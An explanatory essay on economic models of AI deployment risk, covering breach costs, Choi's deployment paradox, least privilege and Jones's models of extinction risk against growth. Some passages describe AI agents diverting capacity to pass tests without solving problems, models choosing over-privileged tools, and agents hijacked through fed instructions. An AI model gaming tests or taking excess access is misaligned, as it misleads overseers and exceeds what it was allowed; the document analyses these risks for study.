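# What stylized economic models of AI deployment risk leave out

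## How economic models weigh AI's output against its harm

Economists who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often use stylized models, which are small sets of equations meant to isolate one trade-off rather than forecast. These models weigh the output AI adds when a firm or country uses it against the damage that use may cause, which ranges from a stolen database to human extinction. Given a handful of numbers, a model returns a recommendation, such as how widely to deploy AI or how large a chance of disaster to accept. The recommendation doesn't reflect anything the equations leave out, so anyone who means to act on it needs to know what is missing.

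A hospital that buys an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks by itself, has to decide how much access to give it. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, agents can take over administrative work, ease burnout among clinicians and help coordinate care. But an agent with broad access to records, billing and messaging could also remove information, change passwords or alter doctors' orders, and an outsider could take control of it by feeding it instructions. A less serious failure happened in 2024, when a transcription agent joined a meeting of physicians at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It wrote up their discussion of seven patients and emailed the summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a company that sells digital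 security, 28% of health organisations already had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

Suppose the hospital is considering three levels of access. The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars a year, except for the cost of a breach, which is the 2026 healthcare average of $6.64 million. *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that average from IBM's yearly study.

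| Access for the agent | Benefit | Chance of a breach | Expected breach loss | Defence spending | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments only | 0.30 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Reading patient records | 1.00 | 6% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reading and changing records, orders and bills | 1.60 | 15% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The hospital does best to let the agent read records and to stop there. The last column follows from a formula that serves as the skeleton of the whole literature:

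net value = benefit of deployment − (probability of harm × size of harm) − spending on safety

In one family of models, a firm gains productivity from AI but loses money when intruders get in through it. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), the firm chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defence.

The other family of models considers a whole society in which AI speeds up economic growth but may kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) works out how long such a society should run AI and at what probability of extinction it should refuse to adopt it.

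### Expected value, utility and risk aversion

The fourth column of the table lists expected values. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 6% chance of losing $6.64 million has an expected value of about $400,000, which is the average loss over many such years or many such hospitals. In any given year, the hospital loses either nothing or $6.64 million.

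Choi's firm is risk-neutral because it ranks its options by expected profit. It would be indifferent between a certain bill of $400,000 and the 6% chance of the large bill. A big hospital chain might be nearly risk-neutral too, but a rural clinic that one breach would bankrupt should not be, and it would pay extra to avoid the risk.

Economists use utility, a number for how good an outcome is to the person who lives through it. They average utilities instead of dollars to get expected utility. In the form that Jones uses, the utility of consuming an amount c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) plus a constant, or the logarithm of c plus a constant when γ equals 1. The parameter γ, called risk aversion, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half of what it was if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an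 eighth if γ is 3.

Suppose a coin toss will leave a household with either $50,000 or $150,000 to spend, an expected value of $100,000. If the household's risk aversion, γ, is 1, it would accept as little as $86,600 for certain instead of the toss. It would accept $75,000 if γ is 2 and about $67,100 if γ is 3.

Another reason to use utility in a model of catastrophe is that extinction has no price in dollars. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and chooses the constant so that being alive has positive utility, which puts consumption and survival on one scale. When γ is above 1, utility stays below a fixed ceiling no matter how much consumption grows, so the value of growth is also limited.

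### Choices, parameters and feedback

In these models, the decision-maker sets the choice variables, and the modeller sets the parameters beforehand. Choi's firm chooses deployment (α), which is how widely it uses AI in its work, and defence spending (d). The model's parameters are capability (θ), which is how productive each deployed unit of AI is; loss severity (λ), which is how much damage a successful breach does per unit of deployment and capability; and readiness (μ), which is the part of AI's value that comes from the firm's own organisation and adds nothing to breach damage. In Jones's simplest model, society chooses only how many years to run the AI. The parameters are the growth rate and the catastrophe hazard (δ), which here is the chance per year of use that AI ends human life.

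A quantity is exogenous if it is fixed outside the model, and endogenous if choices within the model help determine it. In the hospital's table, the cost of a breach is exogenous because it is $6.64 million whatever the agent can reach, while the chance of a breach is endogenous because it rises with access. Different models can treat the same quantity differently. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model, the standard model of security spending, treats a firm's vulnerability as exogenous, as Choi points out, whereas the firm in Choi's model creates some of its vulnerability by deploying AI. A single risk can also have both exogenous and endogenous parts. Jones's hazard might be fixed at 1% a year, but society chooses the number of years, and ten years of use would carry a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

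The number of outcomes an economic model allows can depend on whether it treats the probability of harm as fixed. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The more capacity they divert in total, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. The model has exactly one equilibrium, a state in which no one has a reason to act differently, if the probability of that loss is fixed, but it can have several if the probability depends on how much capacity the agents divert.

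A feedback loop explains why the same parameters can support either an economy with little diversion and high consumption or one with a lot of diversion and low consumption. When a loss becomes more likely, the expected profit from useful work falls but the agent's test score doesn't change. Diverting therefore becomes relatively more attractive, and more diversion makes the loss even more likely. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers produced a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is thin evidence about real economies, but it points away from the case with two possible outcomes.

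### Risk and uncertainty

All the calculations so far treat the probabilities as known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

Two urns illustrate the difference between known and unknown odds. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, so the chance of drawing red is one half. The second holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn, and many prefer it whichever colour pays. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain that preference, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than black there should prefer the second urn when black pays. These people are reacting to not knowing the odds. A newer name for this situation is deep uncertainty, which means that nobody can defend any single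 set of probabilities over the others.

Much of what matters about AI is closer to the second urn. The hospital at least has data on the size of its possible loss. For the IBM study, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach. Researchers can use such a sample to estimate what breaches cost but not how often they happen, so the 6% in the table would have to come from somewhere else. For extinction, there is no record of any kind. Jones tries hazards of 1% and 2% a year only to make the trade-offs visible, and calls both values "completely made up". Part of the danger is that the multiplication works just as well with an invented probability as with a measured one. Some decision rules need no probabilities, such as maximin, which chooses the action whose worst case is least bad.

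### The case for small models

These models are worth using even though they are crude, for reasons Knight gave in the opening chapter of the same book. Mechanics describes how bodies would move without friction, a condition that no real machine meets, but engineers use it because they know how to correct for what it ignores. The method works when a few elements recur across many situations and are important enough to dominate them. Adding more factors does not always help, because past a certain number the reasoning becomes unmanageable, errors creep in, and the results lose more generality than they gain in fit to any particular case.

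Small models of AI risk can clarify which factors matter most and which should be kept separate. Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, found that once γ, which sets the shape of utility, reaches 2, going from very fast growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk of extinction only a little, whereas raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts it enormously. Few people would have guessed without the equations that the shape of utility matters so much more than how far the technology raises consumption. Choi separates readiness from loss severity, which makes it clear that redesigning a firm's workflows has a different benefit from limiting what an intruder can reach.

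Jones and Choi are also modest about their numbers. Jones writes that his goal is "not to provide an exact answer", because the answer depends on parameters nobody can pin down. Choi presents his figures as consistent illustrations of his model, not as estimates of how much AI any industry uses. Both list what they left out. Jones's list includes spending on AI safety, the option of waiting until the risk has come down, and the common instinct that a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Choi's includes change over time and attackers who adapt. Saying that one of these models omits something is therefore not a strong objection, since its author has usually already acknowledged the omission.

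Knight complained that theorists forget they made unreal assumptions, that practical people forget it even more readily, and that both apply the conclusions directly to concrete cases. He compared the resulting policies to perpetual motion schemes, which take a simplification that is valid in theoretical physics, ignoring friction, and apply it to real machines.

### When an omission matters

An omission is important if including the missing factor changes what a firm or a government should do. It can change how much deployment the model recommends, whether that amount rises or falls as AI improves, or which policy instrument works best. The hospital's table is enough to test this.

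Many omissions fail the test because they don't change which level of access is best. The table leaves out the agent's licence fee, say $20,000 a year at every level of access, but subtracting it from all three rows still leaves reading records as the best option. An error in the size of the loss may not matter either. If breaches cost about $10 million, 50% more than the table assumes, the hospital should still let the agent read records. If they cost twice what the table assumes, the net value of reading records falls to roughly zero and the hospital should confine the agent to appointments. The best option changes at $11 million, so a missing breach cost affects the amount of deployment only if it raises the total above that figure.

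If the AI improves so that every benefit in the table grows by half, and the damage from a breach stays the same, the hospital should move up to the widest access. But a more capable agent may also reach further into the hospital's systems, and a breach through it may do more damage. If the damage triples, the best choice is appointments only, which is less deployment than before the AI improved. A model that treats the damage from a breach as fixed could not produce this result.

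An omission can also change which policy instrument a regulator chooses. In the original table, if a regulator worried about breaches forbids agents to change records, the hospital's net value is $0.40 million. But if dividing the record system into sealed compartments would cost $0.2 million a year and cut the damage from any breach to a third, the widest access would then yield about $0.77 million. A regulator whose model treats the size of the loss as exogenous could compare a ban with a spending requirement, but would not consider compartments.

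### Three assumptions under review

The first assumption to test this way is that decision-makers know the loss distribution, meaning the possible losses and the probability of each. The table reduces this distribution to its average, which can hide rare, very large losses. A hundred breaches of $6.64 million each have the same average as ninety-nine breaches of $1 million and one of $565 million. A hospital could budget for a $6.64 million breach but might not survive a $565 million one, and it could watch dozens of breaches at other hospitals without learning that one so large was possible.

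The models also treat AI capability as exogenous. Choi's firm can choose between an older AI system and a newer one but can't improve either, and Jones's models take the growth that AI brings as given. In practice, current customers help fund future systems and provide experience that developers learn from. If that effect is strong, limiting deployment also slows capability growth, and a regulator should count both effects.

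Most of these models treat attackers as passive. In Choi's equations, a breach becomes more likely as deployment widens and less likely as defence spending rises, but nobody decides whom to attack or how hard to try. Real attackers do seem to make these choices. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), 62% of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, most often finance and energy firms, and attacks were getting cheaper to launch while breaches grew more expensive for the victims. This pattern is consistent with deliberate targeting but doesn't prove it, because IBM sells security products and its sample contains only organisations that were breached. If the targeting is deliberate, the hospital's 6% depends on what its records are worth to a thief and how well other hospitals protect theirs, and is not a fixed property of its computers.

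## A firm choosing how far to deploy when breaches are costly

Most economic models of a firm's security decisions build on Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Their firm has one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. An attack on the list would succeed with probability v. L is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that an attack occurs, so the firm's expected loss is vL. The firm takes v and L as given and chooses only how much to spend on security, z. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before.

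In the simplest version, spending z cuts the chance of a breach from v to v/(1 + kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The firm wants the smallest possible total of remaining expected loss and spending:

vL/(1 + kz) + z

The total is smallest when the last dollar of spending saves one dollar of expected loss, which happens at z = (√(kvL) − 1)/k. Suppose L is $400,000 and the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach. If an attack is certain to succeed without extra security, the firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss. If an attack would succeed half the time, it should spend about $41,400, or 21% of its expected loss. Under this formula, the firm should never spend more than a quarter of its expected loss, however valuable the list is.

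Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of formulas and found that in both, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss. In one family, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With the same $400,000 at stake and a comparable k, the firm should spend money only if v is between just over 10% and about 70%.

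The 37% limit doesn't hold for every formula with diminishing returns, a question Gordon and Loeb left open. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built formulas that meet all of their conditions but make it best to spend close to 50% of the expected loss. These formulas describe risks that a finite sum of money can almost eliminate. For example, if a firm expects to lose $1 million and spending z million dollars multiplies that loss by (1 − z)², then $1 million would buy complete safety. The firm does best to spend $500,000 and accept the remaining expected loss of $250,000. Willemson also showed that relaxing a technical condition on how smoothly the curve bends can push the best share towards 100%.

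Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, acknowledge these exceptions and cite later proofs that extend the 37% limit to many other formulas. So the figure is a reasonable rule of thumb, but its accuracy depends on a curve that few firms can measure. It also doesn't apply to catastrophic losses. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude them because the model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which they consider unrealistic for losses of that size.

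### Letting the firm choose its exposure

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm has no say in how much it stands to lose. Choi gives it one. His firm picks its deployment (α) and its defence spending (d) together, to maximise

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is what AI adds, which is capability (θ) plus readiness (μ) for every unit deployed. The second is the cost of reorganising work around AI, which grows faster than deployment. The fraction in brackets is the probability of a breach, and λαθ is the damage a breach does, where λ is loss severity. Deployment (α) appears in both the probability and the damage because each new agent gives intruders another way in and more to reach once inside.

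To solve the model, hold deployment fixed and find the best defence. One more unit of defence spending reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The firm should keep spending until that saving has fallen to 1, which gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

With that much defence, the probability of a breach is 1/√(λθ) and the expected damage is α√(λθ). Adding the two costs together gives a security burden of 2√(λθ) − 1 for each unit of deployment. Subtract this from θ + μ and the best deployment is

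α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

All of this applies when λθ is above 1. When λθ is 1 or less, even the first unit of defence saves less than it costs, so the firm buys none, and its best deployment is μ + θ(1 − λ). In both cases profit is α²/2, so anything that lowers the best level of deployment also lowers the firm's profit.

Choi's breach formula is the simplest Gordon–Loeb formula with v set to 1 and k to 1/α, so the limit of a quarter still applies. This also makes the model's breach probabilities look strange if read literally. When λθ is below 1, the probability of a breach is 100%, which Choi interprets to mean that the firm leaves the extra exposure from AI undefended, not that a breach is certain. The probability falls as the stakes rise, because firms with more to lose defend themselves more heavily. It doesn't depend on how much AI a firm deploys, because a firm that deploys twice as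 much buys twice as much defence.

Choi illustrates the model with four industries, setting both μ and θ to 2. Without breach risk, a firm in any of the four would choose a deployment of 4.00.

| Industry | Loss severity (λ) | Best deployment | Breach probability | Profit with older AI (θ = 0.5) | Profit with newer AI (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | 84% | 2.30 | 3.42 |
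| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.98 | 66% | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Finance | 1.25 | 1.84 | 63% | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.13 | 0.50 |

### Why better AI can mean less deployment

Choi calls his main result the deployment paradox. If λ is above 1, better AI lowers the best level of deployment until θ reaches λ, then raises it. If λ is 1 or less, better AI never reduces deployment.

The best deployment level falls and then rises as capability (θ) grows because productivity and the security burden grow at different rates. Productivity rises one-for-one with capability. Once the firm starts to defend itself, the security burden rises with the square root of capability, so it climbs steeply at first and then more slowly. For a finance firm, the best deployment level falls from 1.88 when θ is 0.5 to a low of 1.75 when θ is 1.25, then rises to 1.84 when θ is 2 and 3.00 when θ is 5. For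 a healthcare firm, it doesn't reach its low of 1.00 until θ is 2.

This explains why the finance firm in the table turns down the newer system even though its deployment would already be rising again at that level of capability. Raising θ from 0.5 to 2 adds 1.5 to the productivity of each unit. But the security burden per unit rises by 1.54, slightly more than the gain, from 0.63 with the older system, where the firm buys no defence and the whole burden is breach losses, to 2.16 with the newer one. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap. Raising readiness doesn't get the firm out of it, because better workflows increase deployment by the same amount under either system.

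With these values of θ and μ, a firm rejects the upgrade only if λ is above about 1.20, so finance, at 1.25, rejects it only narrowly. This result also depends on how Choi converts dollars into λ. He divides each industry's average breach cost in IBM's 2024 study by the global average of $4.88 million, so an industry with average costs has a λ of exactly 1. The paradox also begins at 1, so every industry with above-average costs is subject to it by construction. If he had set the global average to 0.5, finance would be at about 0.62 and healthcare at 1.00, and none of the four industries would show a paradox at any level of capability. Choi acknowledges that the thresholds depend on this scaling and says his point is that a paradox region exists, not where it lies.

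The inputs also change a lot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026), the latest IBM study puts the average at $6.6 million in healthcare and $6.3 million in finance, against $4.99 million globally. Choi's method would then give healthcare a λ of 1.32 instead of 2.00, and its best deployment would rise from 1.00 to 1.75. Finance would hardly change. A healthcare executive who followed the original numbers would have deployed far less than the new ones support, and an average may not be the right measure of breach costs in the first place.

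### Losses that fall on outsiders

A breach at a bank also hurts its customers and business partners, and the bank doesn't pay for all of that harm. The US Council of Economic Advisers argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such spillovers can make it rational for private firms to invest less in security than is best for society. Choi includes these spillovers through a parameter e, the damage to outsiders for each dollar of damage to the firm.

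The best outcome for society, called the first-best, comes from a planner who controls both deployment and defence. This planner solves the firm's problem with λ replaced by (1 + e)λ. A regulator who can limit deployment but can't control defence can achieve only a second-best. The firm still defends only against its own losses, so the regulator has to cut deployment further than the planner would, to θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ).

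When e is 1, the finance firm's deployment falls from 1.84 to 0.53 in the first-best and to 0.26 in the second-best. For healthcare, where Choi sets e at 1.5, deployment is zero in both cases. These values of e are illustrative, but they show how quickly spillovers can make a profitable deployment harmful to society overall.

Choi concludes that regulators should target the damage from breaches. He favours rules that require firms to divide up their data, limit what each system can reach and keep auditable records of its permissions. He considers orders to spend more on security less useful because they raise d without necessarily lowering λ. Caps on deployment are a fallback for when a regulator can't improve a firm's defences or containment.

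The next table uses his equations to compare these policies side by side for the finance firm with e at 1. He doesn't make this comparison himself. The table assumes that containment could halve λ, and it leaves out the cost of containment.

| Policy | Deployment | Firm's profit | Outsiders' loss | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | 1.69 | 2.91 | −1.22 |
| Deployment cap | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
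| Cap, with the regulator also setting defence | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Containment | 2.76 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 0.73 |
| Containment and a cap | 1.65 | 3.19 | 1.84 | 1.35 |

The ranking supports Choi's advice. Containment alone beats a cap as long as it costs less than 0.70, which is about 40% of the firm's original profit. But outsiders lose slightly more after containment than before it (fourth column). Each breach does half as much damage, but the firm deploys half again as much AI and defends each unit less. In this example, containment would have to cut λ by more than about 60% before outsiders lost less than they did without it. A regulator whose job is to protect customers rather than maximise total value should therefore want a cap as well, though a much looser one than without containment. Choi suggests pairing permission to deploy more widely with conditions on containment, but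 he presents this as a more direct alternative to caps.

The firm needs pushing to reduce λ, even though halving it would more than double its profit. Choi argues that rebuilding years of accumulated access rules gets disproportionately expensive as a firm goes further, so it can be rational to leave part of the problem unfixed. He calls the remainder rational security debt. If he is right, subsidies for containment could work as well as mandates.

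### What Choi concedes

Choi's model covers a single period, with a passive attacker and no competitors. He notes that a firm might adopt a newer system that lowers the firm's value if its rivals have already done so. The model also treats deployment as a single number, although a real firm could respond to a risky upgrade by moving AI into jobs that need less access.

In the model, AI only makes breaches worse, but firms also use it to catch intruders, and accounting for this could reverse the finance result. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, organisations that extensively used AI and automation in security had breach costs $1.93 million lower than those that used none. Subtracting all of that from the finance average would leave $4.37 million and a λ of 0.88, so the paradox would disappear. This overstates the effect, because the finance average already includes firms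 with such tools, and firms that buy them probably differ in other ways. But a much smaller effect would still bring λ below 1.20, the point at which the finance firm accepts the upgrade.

### Does capability have to bring access?

The model's most important assumption is that damage is proportional to capability. Choi claims that firms get value from more capable AI by giving it more access, and that their controls haven't kept up. He doesn't believe that smarter software is inherently more destructive. The newer system in the example is four times as capable as the older one, so in the model it gets four times the access.

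If the newer system had 3.9 times the access instead of four times, the finance firm would accept the upgrade. The healthcare firm would accept at about three times. The paradox as a whole is less sensitive to the assumption about access, because it shrinks gradually. If access grew only with the square root of capability, the range of θ in which better AI reduces deployment in finance would end at about 0.39 instead of 1.25. If access didn't grow with capability at all, that range would vanish. Access could also grow faster than assumed. If it grew with the square of capability, even a retail firm would deploy less with every improvement once θ passed about 0.7.

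Choi supports the assumption with surveys. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. This is evidence that access is excessive, but it doesn't show that access rises with capability. Excessive access is also much older than AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had more permissions than they needed. If firms give broad access to weak and strong systems alike, breaches are expensive (λ is high) but don't get worse as the AI improves, so the paradox doesn't arise.

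The standard remedy for excessive access is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. Companies have mostly applied it by job role, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because their tasks arrive as text and software can work out the necessary permissions when each task is assigned. An agent can't misuse a password it never received, so the protection should hold as agents become more capable. The work came out of an AI safety training course and shows that the approach is feasible, but not how well it would perform across large companies.

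Some link between capability and access may well remain. Much of an agent's value lies in its flexibility, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and passwords at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an attack that would have been prevented if the agent had been limited to reading a single code repository. But the user's next task might be to fix a broken build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. A more capable agent can take on more of these tasks, so its total access over a month will probably grow even if its access at any one moment stays small. An intruder who stays longer could then reach more.

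Firms also can't rely on agents to restrain themselves. In tests across 544 scenarios that the same paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose a more privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have sufficed. Such choices become more common after a tool fails. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling each tool with its privileges reduced premature use of high-privilege tools in every model with a measurable rate of it, and that adding an instruction to prefer less privileged tools reduced it further. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to tolerate temporary failures and to use extra privileges only as a last resort. These methods make misuse less likely, but an intruder who takes over the agent still has whatever access the firm gave it.

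A system that strictly limits access will sometimes refuse a legitimate request, interrupt users for approval or slow the work down. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that fixed rules may block access a task requires while also granting sensitive access it doesn't need. In Choi's model, though, if least privilege halved the newer system's access, the finance firm would still gain from the upgrade even if the refusals and delays cut that system's productivity by more than 40%.

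No direct test of the paradox seems to have appeared between April and December 2026. Choi describes a test that would check whether firms with high breach costs and weak access controls slow or reverse their deployment as AI improves, while similar firms with strong controls don't. If the first group kept expanding steadily, the paradox would not describe them. The high adoption rates in healthcare surveys are not enough to test this, because they show how many organisations use agents, not how that use changes as agents improve. Measuring access is harder, since no existing dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability.

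## A society choosing between faster growth and catastrophe

A firm can usually pay for a breach and carry on, but a society that AI wipes out can't recover. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) uses models to weigh the risk of that loss against the growth AI might bring.

### How long to run the AI

In the first model, society runs AI for T years. Consumption per person (c) grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society therefore survives with probability e^(−δT). If it does, everyone consumes the higher amount forever. Society picks T to maximise

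expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today. Population size and patience only multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice. A society that cares about a thousand future generations should run this AI exactly as long as one that cares only about its own.

Consider one more year of use. It raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also puts everything at risk, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

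u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left. Jones divides the $250,000 by average annual consumption of about $40,000 and gets roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

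Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 today. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), that value rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%.

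| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. With logarithmic utility, doubling the hazard, which Jones assumed rather than estimated, cuts the optimal period of use from 40 years to zero.

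The change is more gradual than those two cases suggest. At a hazard of 1.5% and logarithmic utility, the AI should run for 6.7 years, with a 9.5% chance of extinction. Oddly, the safer the AI is per year, the more total risk society should take, because solving for T gives δT = 1 − 6δ/g. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, society should run the AI for 940 years and accept a 61% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the total chance of extinction never goes above about 5.4%, whatever the hazard.

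### Adopting AI as a single gamble

Jones's second model doesn't need a yearly hazard. Society either adopts AI or doesn't, and adoption carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The answer is a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which adoption is still worthwhile:

risk cutoff = 1 − (lifetime utility without AI / lifetime utility with successful AI)

In Jones's model, consumption without AI grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. He also tries a version in which AI halves mortality, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

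| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The ceiling on utility explains why the cutoffs fall sharply between the first row and the second. With γ at 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. That is 6 at today's consumption and can't exceed 7, so the average American already has 86% of the maximum. Growth can therefore raise this utility by at most a sixth, whereas extinction would eliminate it.

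Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that last sixth anyway. Total utility over time, discounted at 2% a year for impatience and mortality together, is 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoffs of 4.9% and 7.1% follow from these totals. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling, so any chance of infinite consumption, however small, justifies the gamble. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

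Longer lives avoid the ceiling because they add years instead of making each year slightly better. With γ at 2, halving mortality without any extra growth would give a cutoff of about 26%, so growth contributes only about 3 of the 29 percentage points in the table. But this assumes that only AI can deliver longer lives. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality anyway, the cutoff with 10% growth falls to 4.3%. A government using this model should therefore care a great deal about how much medicine could achieve without the dangerous kind of AI.

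Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case and keeps γ at 2. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. Part of the reason is that births stay constant, so longer lives also mean more people. In a simpler example without discounting, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, Jones gets a cutoff of 50%.

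### Paying to reduce the risk

The cutoffs don't account for society's ability to reduce the risk. If cheap safety work could cut a 6% risk to 3%, a society with γ at 2 should adopt an AI system it would otherwise refuse. Jones (2025) considers safety spending separately in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumes that AI is coming regardless and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer.

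If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced activity to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

How much of that $100,000 is worth spending depends on what the money buys. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can eliminate only half of it. Each full year's worth of GDP that society spends halves the part that is still removable. If G is total spending in years of GDP,

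remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G

For people who value only their own lives, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also cared about one future generation the size of the present one, the best choice would be to spend 29.5%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the other main inputs over similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

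Those percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, and there's no data on how effective the spending would be. The best level of spending is very sensitive to that effectiveness. If a year of GDP removed 20% of the removable risk instead of half, the best level would still be 7.2% of GDP, but at about 15% it would be zero. It would also be zero if the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. So the case for spending at least 1% of GDP is reasonably strong for anyone who thinks the risk is around 1% and that safety research works moderately well, but the model provides no evidence for either belief.

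### A hazard that rises with consumption

Jones's gamble is over as soon as society adopts AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider dangers that build up afterwards. They imagine AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the important decisions. Even if its goals start out compatible with human welfare, rapid growth could have side effects, such as pollution or new weapons, that the AI fails to correct. They represent this with a yearly hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption:

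hazard = ε × log(consumption)

where ε sets how dangerous growth is. Extinction is then certain eventually, and faster growth brings it closer. With γ at 1.5 or 2, Growiec and Prettner find that society should refuse such AI unless ε is practically zero. They also try a hazard with an upper limit. With γ at 1.5, growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable limit is about 0.009% a year.

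They are much stricter than Jones even about a one-time risk. In the same example, their cutoff for immediate extinction is 0.28%. (Their text prints 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) Much of the difference comes from how they value life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put subsistence at around a dollar a year. That multiple also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's models. With Jones's value, the same growth and discount rates give a cutoff of about 16%.

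The same correction greatly changes the result for the rising hazard. Suppose the hazard starts at zero today and rises with the logarithm of consumption. With γ at 1.5 and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption, society should accept a hazard that climbs by up to 0.02 percentage points a year. At that maximum rate, the hazard would pass 1% a year after about five decades, and humanity would last another 86 years on average. Few people would call that cautious, but it follows from the 3% discount rate, which makes a year of life a century from now count for only 5% of a year today.

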